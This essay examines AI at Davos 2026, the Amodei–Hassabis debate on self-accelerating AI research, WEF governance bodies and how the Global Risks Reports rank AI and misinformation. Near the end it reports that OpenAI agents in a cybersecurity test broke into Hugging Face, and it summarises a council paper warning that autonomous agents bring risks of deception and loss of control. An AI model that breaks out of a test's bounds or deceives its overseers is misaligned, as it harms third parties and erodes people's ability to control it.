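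The heads of government mostly discussed AI as a matter of national strength. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said on 20 January that Canada was working with other democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and giant cloud companies. Donald Trump said the next day that the United States was far ahead of China in AI. Two years earlier, China's premier had called at Davos for red lines on AI. Semafor credited Fink with restoring the meeting's importance by bringing Trump to Davos.

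### Amodei's loop and Hassabis's objection

The fullest discussion of where AI was heading was a session called "The Day After AGI", in which Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, questioned Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the World Economic Forum's published transcript, both men are more careful than many headlines suggested.

Amodei expects AI to speed up its own development. A company would use a model that is good at writing code and doing AI research to produce a better model sooner, then use that one to build the next. He said that some Anthropic engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote, and that a model "might" be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish. He acknowledged that AI could not speed up every part of the process, because companies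 would still have to wait for chips and long training runs.

Hassabis accepted that coding and mathematics would be automated early, because a computer can check the answer quickly. In natural science, somebody may have to make a new compound in a laboratory to test a prediction about it. He also thought current systems lacked the highest form of scientific creativity, which is coming up with the question or theory in the first place. That is harder than solving a problem someone else has posed. He said "one or two missing ingredients" might remain, and that robots and other hardware could slow the process further.

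These are two separate objections, and the one about creativity weakens Amodei's argument more. Slow experiments would delay new medicines, but they need not slow Amodei's loop, since much AI research consists of writing code and measuring the result. If better models depend on ideas that AI cannot come up with, however, faster coding will bring only limited progress. Hassabis named two lines of research that might then be needed, world models, which LeCun had also called for in 2024, and continual learning, which lets a model keep learning after its training ends.

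Evidence from later in 2026 favours Amodei on speed. In November, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Hassabis had expected progress to come first on tasks of this kind.

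This disagreement led to different timelines. Amodei thought his 2025 forecast of Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027 would prove roughly right, and he later gave one to two years, "maybe a little longer", for AI to become better than people at everything. Hassabis kept to his estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade, and also gave a range of five to ten years. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Hassabis counts working robots as part of AGI.

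They disagreed less about jobs than their reputations suggest. Amodei stood by his 2025 warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. He saw early signs of this in software and expected Anthropic to need fewer junior and mid-level staff. Minton Beddoes pointed out that the economic studies she had seen attributed the rise in US unemployment to over-hiring after the pandemic. Amodei agreed that AI had not affected the labour market when he gave the warning. He said that people had moved from farms to factories and then to offices, and could adapt again, but perhaps not fast enough.

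Hassabis expected AI to start affecting internships and junior posts in 2026, but thought that new and perhaps more meaningful jobs would make up for this over the next five years. He advised students to become extremely good with AI tools, which might teach them more than a traditional internship. This may help an individual student, but it helps less if every applicant does the same and companies need fewer of them. He did not extend his prediction about new jobs to the period after AGI, and was surprised by how few economists were studying that period.

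### Could they slow down?

Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be better for society, but would require coordination between companies and between countries, above all the United States and China. He suggested minimum safety standards as a start. When Amodei said he would also prefer Hassabis's longer timeline, Minton Beddoes told him he could just slow down.

He replied that he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He proposed to stop selling them chips. The race would then be between him and Hassabis, he said, and he was "very confident" they could work something out.

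The US government had recently decided to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would profit from making the cases. The comparison is exaggerated, since chips are also used to run hospitals and online shops. Anthropic also benefits when its Chinese competitors have less computing power. But his underlying argument doesn't depend on the comparison. If American companies need a lead of a few years over China to develop AI cautiously, selling the chips reduces that lead. His argument is weaker in assuming that American companies would use the lead to work on safety, because Anthropic was also racing against OpenAI, xAI and Meta.

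In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. In November Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit.

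The proposed 90-day wait targets the loop that Amodei described in Davos, but it is short. If a company produces a much stronger model every six months, the wait would stretch each round to nine months, and a forecast of one to two years would become one and a half to three. That is well short of the five to ten years both men said they would prefer, and the delay would be smaller if older models kept working on the next one during the wait. The power to block training could matter much more, depending on how readily a government used it. An American law also would not bind Chinese developers, which was the reason Amodei gave in January for not slowing down.

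Even so, his position had changed a lot. In January he treated coordination among American companies as something two chief executives could settle once the chip sales stopped, but by November he wanted the state to enforce it. At the Davos session both men said publicly that they would like more time, which makes it harder for either to oppose such rules later, but there is no sign that the session caused his change of position.

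### From "Governance" to "Global"

While the debate at Davos was turning to loss of control over AI, the Forum's main AI programme was moving towards helping companies use the technology. The AI Governance Alliance, launched in 2023, is now called the AI Global Alliance, with the same initials. The Forum's page *About the AI Global Alliance* uses the new name even for the launch and doesn't date the change. But the Forum still credits a September 2025 playbook to the AI Governance Alliance, and its podcast used the new name a few weeks after Davos 2026, so the change probably came between the two.

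The Alliance now belongs to the Centre for AI Excellence. Cathy Li heads the Centre and oversees the Alliance, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cathy Li*. An older Forum biography lists her as deputy head of C4IR. Another Forum biography lists her as head of the new Centre but uses the Alliance's old name, which suggests that the Centre was created before the Alliance was renamed.

C4IR continues mainly as a network. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) counts 23 independent national and thematic centres, and the five that Brende welcomed at Davos are in France, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates, which has two. The World Economic Forum (2025) had announced the French one, the European Centre for AI Excellence, as part of the C4IR network. Despite its name, it is separate from the Centre that Li runs.

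The Alliance has grown to 603 members from more than 500 organisations, over twice its size in January 2024. Two of its three original working groups dealt with safe systems and regulation, but the World Economic Forum's *Initiatives* now lists seven workstreams, of which two cover those subjects. The other five are about AI in industry, companies built around AI, energy, regional competitiveness and a scheme called MINDS, which picks out successful uses of AI.

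The publications show a similar balance. From January 2025 to June 2026 the Alliance's timeline lists twelve, counting the *Industries in the Intelligent Age* series as one. Three are mainly about responsible use or governance, and the other nine help companies and countries adopt AI, invest in it or power it. The three are worth having:

- *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (September 2025) offers nine "plays" for turning an organisation's principles into practice.
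- *AI Agents in Action: Foundations for Evaluation and Governance* (November 2025) classifies AI agents by their role, autonomy, predictability and setting, so that riskier ones get stronger safeguards.
- *AI Agents in Action: A Playbook for Trusted Adoption, Authorization and Scaling* (May 2026) introduces a profile for each agent that sets out what it can do and what it is authorised to do.

The agent profile is the most practical of these ideas. A company whose agent pays invoices, for example, could use one to set which payments the agent may make alone, keep a record that auditors can check and name the person who answers for mistakes. The profile helps companies that deploy agents, but it gives developers no test for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to train or release. The lack of such a test was also the main gap in the Presidio framework of 2024. The World Economic Forum's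 *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities* describes a workstream that brings together technical leaders to agree on safety practices for advanced models, but the only publication it lists is this playbook.

Consultancies worked on all ten papers published since September 2025: Accenture on five, Bain and Capgemini on two each, and Kearney on one. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, and Bain's chair emeritus, Orit Gadiesh, are also Forum trustees. Consultancies know a great deal about how companies use AI, but they also earn money by advising companies to use more of it, so papers they work on are unlikely to conclude often that clients should wait.

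The Forum did continue its governance work. It published a handful of governance papers in 2024 and about as many since, while the number on adoption rose. Its Centre for AI Excellence keeps "trustworthy technology and effective governance" as one of its three pillars, after adoption and preparing countries for AI. Companies are deploying AI agents anyway, so advice on doing it safely has some value.

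### Bengio's council

The Forum's more serious work on extreme risks now comes from a much smaller group, the Global Future Council on AGI, which is one of its temporary panels of outside experts. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Akiko Murakami, who directs Japan's AI Safety Institute. Bengio recorded an interview about the dangers of AI for the Forum's podcast at Davos in 2026. In June 2025 he had founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI without goals of its own, as he had recommended at Davos earlier that year.

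Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the Centre, said on the same podcast that the council defines AGI as a system that can do tasks requiring human-like cognition across a range of digital settings. This definition leaves out the robots that Hassabis includes, so AGI could arrive years earlier under it than under his.

The World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence lists five papers between October 2025 and July 2026, all about risk, preparation or international cooperation. That is more than the Alliance published on governance in the same period. *Agency, Misalignment and Control* (April 2026) warns that agents are quickly gaining autonomy and that this brings risks of deception, loss of control and misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). It makes recommendations to developers, governments and companies that use agents.

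*Timelines and Policy Preparedness* (May 2026) addresses the problem that Amodei and Hassabis left open. Governments keep putting off action because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. The paper argues that they should stop trying to predict the date and prepare for several possibilities, starting with "no-regrets" actions, which make sense whether AGI is near or far. For example, hiring people who can test AI models would be useful to a government under either man's forecast.

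This is good advice for minor measures, but major ones are harder to decide on. A long halt to training, or a large fund for displaced office workers, may look wasteful if AGI is ten years away and come too late if it is two years away. To make those decisions, a government still needs some idea of when AGI will arrive, or at least a warning sign. The council's July 2026 paper, *Cybersecurity as an early indicator of frontier AI capabilities*, argues that hacking and cyber defence could provide one, because a jump in AI's abilities may show up there before it shows up in standard benchmarks.

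## How the Global Risks Reports ranked AI and misinformation, 2015 to 2026

Each January, a few days before Davos, the Forum publishes its Global Risks Report, which ranks about 33 risks by how severe a group of experts and leaders expect them to be. The 2026 report ranked AI 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. Both rankings come from the same survey, so some news outlets were wrong to treat the gap between them as a sudden rise in concern about AI.

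### Who answers, and how scores become ranks

The rankings come from the Global Risks Perception Survey, which the Forum sends to people in its own network in universities, companies, governments, international organisations and civil society groups. For the 2026 report, it collected answers from 12 August to 22 September 2025. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the Forum received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302, after discarding duplicates and responses from people who spent less than two minutes on the survey or answered only questions about themselves. Of the remaining respondents, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk.

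Respondents score each risk from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Severity means the damage to people, the economy or natural resources on a global scale. The Forum ranks the risks by the simple average of their scores, from highest to lowest. Neighbouring risks in the ranking may therefore be half a point apart or almost level.

The Forum also asks respondents which single risk is most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year, and ranks the risks by number of votes. AI came eighth for 2026, chosen by 4% of respondents, or roughly 50 people. It came 30th in the two-year ranking and fifth in the ten-year ranking, both of which use average scores. About 50 votes were enough to place AI eighth, but that many people barely affect an average, which is high only if most respondents consider the risk serious.

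For years the Forum produced the report with two companies that help clients manage risk, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan and Zurich Insurance. The Forum thanked both in *The Global Risks Report 2024* (World Economic Forum, 2024) for help in shaping the "themes and narrative". It describes the 2026 edition as its work alone, but Marsh (2026) says both companies remain strategic partners of the Forum and members of its risks advisory board. Insurers and brokers benefit when clients worry about risk, but these two companies had more chance to influence the report's commentary than its rankings, because the rankings come from respondents' scores.

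### From a theme to an item of its own

The Forum discussed AI in its reports before ranking it. In 2015 it made emerging technology one of its "risks in focus" and discussed the ethical problems of AI and biotechnology. Two years later it added a module on 12 technologies, from 3D printing to space travel, to a survey that some 750 experts answered. They rated AI and robotics, treated as one technology, highest for potential benefit, potential harm and need for better governance, according to the World Economic Forum's *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017).

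The full module gives a calmer picture than that summary. In the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017), the 12 technologies averaged 5.6 for benefits, a likelihood of 55% to 75%, and 3.8 for harms, a likelihood of 25% to 45%. Respondents did not rate harm as more likely than benefit for any of them. More than 40% chose AI and robotics as one of the three technologies most in need of better governance, but more than 40% also chose biotechnology. The Forum noted that many places already regulated biotechnology strictly and that an international biodiversity treaty covered it, while most countries governed AI only lightly, through rules written for things like data and industrial robots.

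An accompanying chapter dealt mainly with AI built for narrow tasks, such as trading programs that had contributed to sudden stock market crashes. It also mentioned the fear that a superintelligent system might pursue goals incompatible with human survival. The module did not rank AI against war or climate change, so its results are not comparable with the later rankings.

In 2022 the main list still covered AI only under a general item on the harmful effects of technological advances. AI got its own item, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", in the survey of September and October 2023, the first survey since ChatGPT's release. According to the survey appendix to the World Economic Forum's 2024 report, the Forum split this item from one on frontier technologies.

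Misinformation and disinformation, false content spread by mistake or on purpose, joined the current list a year earlier. The Forum had already warned about the rapid spread of misinformation in 2013. IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks* records that the item was outside the top ten over both periods in the 2023 report. The 2024 report ranked it first over the two-year period.

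| Report | People who rated severity | AI, two years | AI, ten years | Misinformation, two years | Misinformation, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,312 | 29th | 6th | 1st | 5th |
| 2025 | 780 | 31st | 6th | 1st | 5th |
| 2026 | 1,105 | 30th | 5th | 2nd | 4th |

### The rise that was mostly a gap

The Global Risks Report 2026 ranked AI 30th for the period to 2028 and fifth for the period to 2036. The same people answered both questions within the same six weeks, and the difference shows that they expected the harm from AI to grow faster than most other kinds. To see whether concern had increased since the previous survey, we have to compare the ten-year ranks, which were sixth in 2025 and fifth in 2026.

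Even that one-place rise may have had nothing to do with AI. The top three risks over ten years were the same in both reports, and inequality stayed seventh. Natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth, which moved misinformation up from fifth to fourth and AI from sixth to fifth. This would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about misinformation or AI.

The gap between the two-year and ten-year rankings wasn't new either. It was 23 places in 2024 and 25 in both 2025 and 2026. Respondents also gave nearly every risk a higher severity score over ten years than over two. This was true of all 33 risks in the World Economic Forum's 2025 report and all but one in the 2026 report.

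Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) nevertheless described AI as "surging" from 30th place to fifth, and linked this to growing anxiety about its rapid adoption. Invezz's *10 threats that could disrupt world economy next* (2026) reported a sharp climb in the ten-year ranking, although AI had moved only one place there. Brewer and Handley's CNBC article, *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business*, gave AI and trade conflict equal prominence in its headline. The Forum had encouraged this kind of reading in its own article on the 2024 report, inviting readers to "fast-forward 10 years" and see the threat from AI rise from 29th to sixth.

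A different mistake, combining the results of two survey questions, was common in 2024. Misinformation of every kind, AI-generated or not, ranked first over two years. "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" was an option in a separate question about the coming year, where respondents could choose up to five risks. It came second with 53%, behind extreme weather with 66%. Ivison's *WEF's worst global threats* called AI-powered misinformation the biggest short-term threat. Commercial Risk made the same mistake in its headline, *AI-driven disinformation tops WEF's global risk list as elections loom*.

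### What else can move a rank

Mark Elsner, who heads the Forum's work on global risks, said on a Forum podcast that the report captures "the perceptions of this group of experts and decision-makers". That description is fair but often overlooked. Euronews (2025), for example, reported that the survey had found false content to be seriously harming the geopolitical environment, when the survey shows only that respondents believe this. The respondents are not a random sample, and the group changes in size and membership every year, so a move of a place or two in the rankings means very little.

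The items overlap as well. A fake video of a candidate is both misinformation and an adverse outcome of AI. Someone who worries that AI will replace office workers might give a high score to AI, unemployment or both. When respondents can choose only one risk, as in the question about the coming year, overlapping items split the vote.

The Forum also keeps changing the list of risks. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) listed 32, the 2024 report listed 34, and reports since then have listed 33. For the 2024 report, the Forum added seven risks and removed others, including the failure to mitigate climate change. Removing a risk raises the rank of every risk below it, even if no one's opinion has changed.

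Crime is a good example of how a new label can change a risk's ranking. "Illicit economic activity" ranked 31st over ten years in 2024. For the next survey, the Forum added cybercrime to this item and narrowed its separate cyber item to espionage and warfare, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025). Crime rose 16 places to 15th. In the following survey, the Forum changed the cyber item's name back to "cyber insecurity", and crime fell 14 places to 29th. Many of the experts surveyed were probably worried about hackers throughout and recorded that worry under whichever label seemed to fit, rather than becoming much more worried about crime for one year.

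The AI item has kept its name since 2024, so its ranks are easier to compare than most. The yearly votes are harder to compare because the format changed. In 2024, respondents could pick five risks from a list of 20, and 53% chose AI-generated misinformation as a likely crisis. In 2026, they could pick one from 33, and 7% chose misinformation, so the drop doesn't mean that concern collapsed.

### Did misinformation deserve first place?

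The Forum attributed the 2024 result to upcoming elections, in which close to three billion people were due to vote over the next two years. It warned that false information might undermine the legitimacy of the newly elected governments and lead to unrest. It also feared that governments would use the problem as an excuse for censorship.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, cited the ranking when he introduced an interview with Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS. Wiblin thought fears about misinformation were somewhat exaggerated, and Mercier explained why people are harder to fool than is commonly thought. Communication can only evolve if listeners benefit from it on average, because listeners who were easily deceived would do better to ignore everyone. People therefore judge what they hear by what they already believe and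 how much they trust the speaker. Mercier added that people who refuse vaccines have usually heard the accurate account too, so their main error is rejecting it.

The fullest criticism came after the 2024 elections, in Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), which reviewed the evidence on generative AI in those elections and concluded that the predicted large effects had not occurred. Simon and Altay argue that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more. They accept that AI makes persuasive material cheaper to produce, but argue that production was never the main obstacle, because voters already have party loyalties, pay little attention and distrust unfamiliar sources. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, an eight-month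 advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout.

This is strong evidence against the idea that large amounts of AI-made advertising will decide elections. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because most of those experiments tested ordinary campaign methods, whereas a chatbot can answer each of a voter's objections. Simon and Altay also misread the Forum's survey slightly. They write that leaders twice listed AI itself as a potentially severe risk over the next two years, but respondents ranked it 29th and then 31st.

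Other writers also saw little effect on the elections but drew different conclusions. Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *The AI Election Panic*, thought the limited impact of AI-made content was a reason not to ban political deepfakes, since a ban could restrict legitimate speech. Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* accepted in mid-2024 that the effect on voters had seemed minimal, but warned against a false sense of security.

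Defenders of the ranking can point out that false information can do harm without changing votes. The Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on defence and foreign policy, noted that people use AI fakes to harass women and members of vulnerable groups and drive them out of public life, which studies of vote shares would not detect. False information can also make other dangers worse, for instance by inflaming a war or slowing the response to a flood, so someone might reasonably rate it above a risk that does more direct damage. And a warning can be useful even if the worst does not happen. UNMC, an American medical centre, republished an article that treated the 2024 result as a call to prepare and rejected the charge that it was a pretext for censorship.

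The Forum's later evidence adds less than it seems to. The Global Risks Report 2026 lists seven countries where fabricated content had circulated in recent elections, including Ireland, India and Argentina, but the list doesn't show that the content did much damage. The report also cites polls in which 58% of people were concerned about telling truth from falsehood in online news, and 87% of people in the UK were concerned about deepfakes affecting elections. These polls also measure worry, and can't show that it is justified.

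All this is a good reason to take misinformation seriously, but not to rank it first. The World Economic Forum's 2025 report ranked it above armed conflict as a risk over the next two years, although 23% of respondents had just chosen armed conflict as the most likely crisis of 2025. Trijsburg (2025), in *Disinformation in 2024 was rife, and it's likely to bring more risks*, took misinformation's second year in first place as confirmation of the danger. But the Forum's survey closed on 18 October 2024, before the American presidential election, so respondents could not have judged the whole election year. Misinformation lost first place in 2026, when geoeconomic confrontation, which covers tariffs, sanctions and similar measures, rose eight places to overtake it.

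### AI's short-term rank after the incidents of 2026

In 2025, AI slipped to 31st in the ranking of risks over the next two years, and the Forum warned against complacency. A year later AI ranked 30th, and the Forum suggested that respondents might think harm from AI was still fairly distant, or might be counting it under more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. Their other answers suggest that many were indeed relaxed. When asked about technology in general, 32% expected the next two years to be calm or stable, a fairly positive result for this survey.

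Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out that respondents answered before the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026. They also answered before that year's AI security incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that break-in, it is hard to see serious trouble from AI as a distant prospect.

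However, the break-in does not prove that 30th place was wrong. Respondents were rating damage on a global scale, and an attack on one company causes far less than a war or a drought. The two-year period they were rating also runs until 2028.

It may not raise AI's rank much either. People alarmed by AI agents that hack could give a higher score to cyber insecurity, which was already sixth over two years, and leave their score for AI unchanged. AI could then stay near 30th even if respondents have become much more afraid of what it can do, so the scores for both items would be a better guide to whether the incidents changed minds than AI's rank alone. If the Forum kept to its usual timetable, it collected answers for the January 2027 report within about three months of the break-in.
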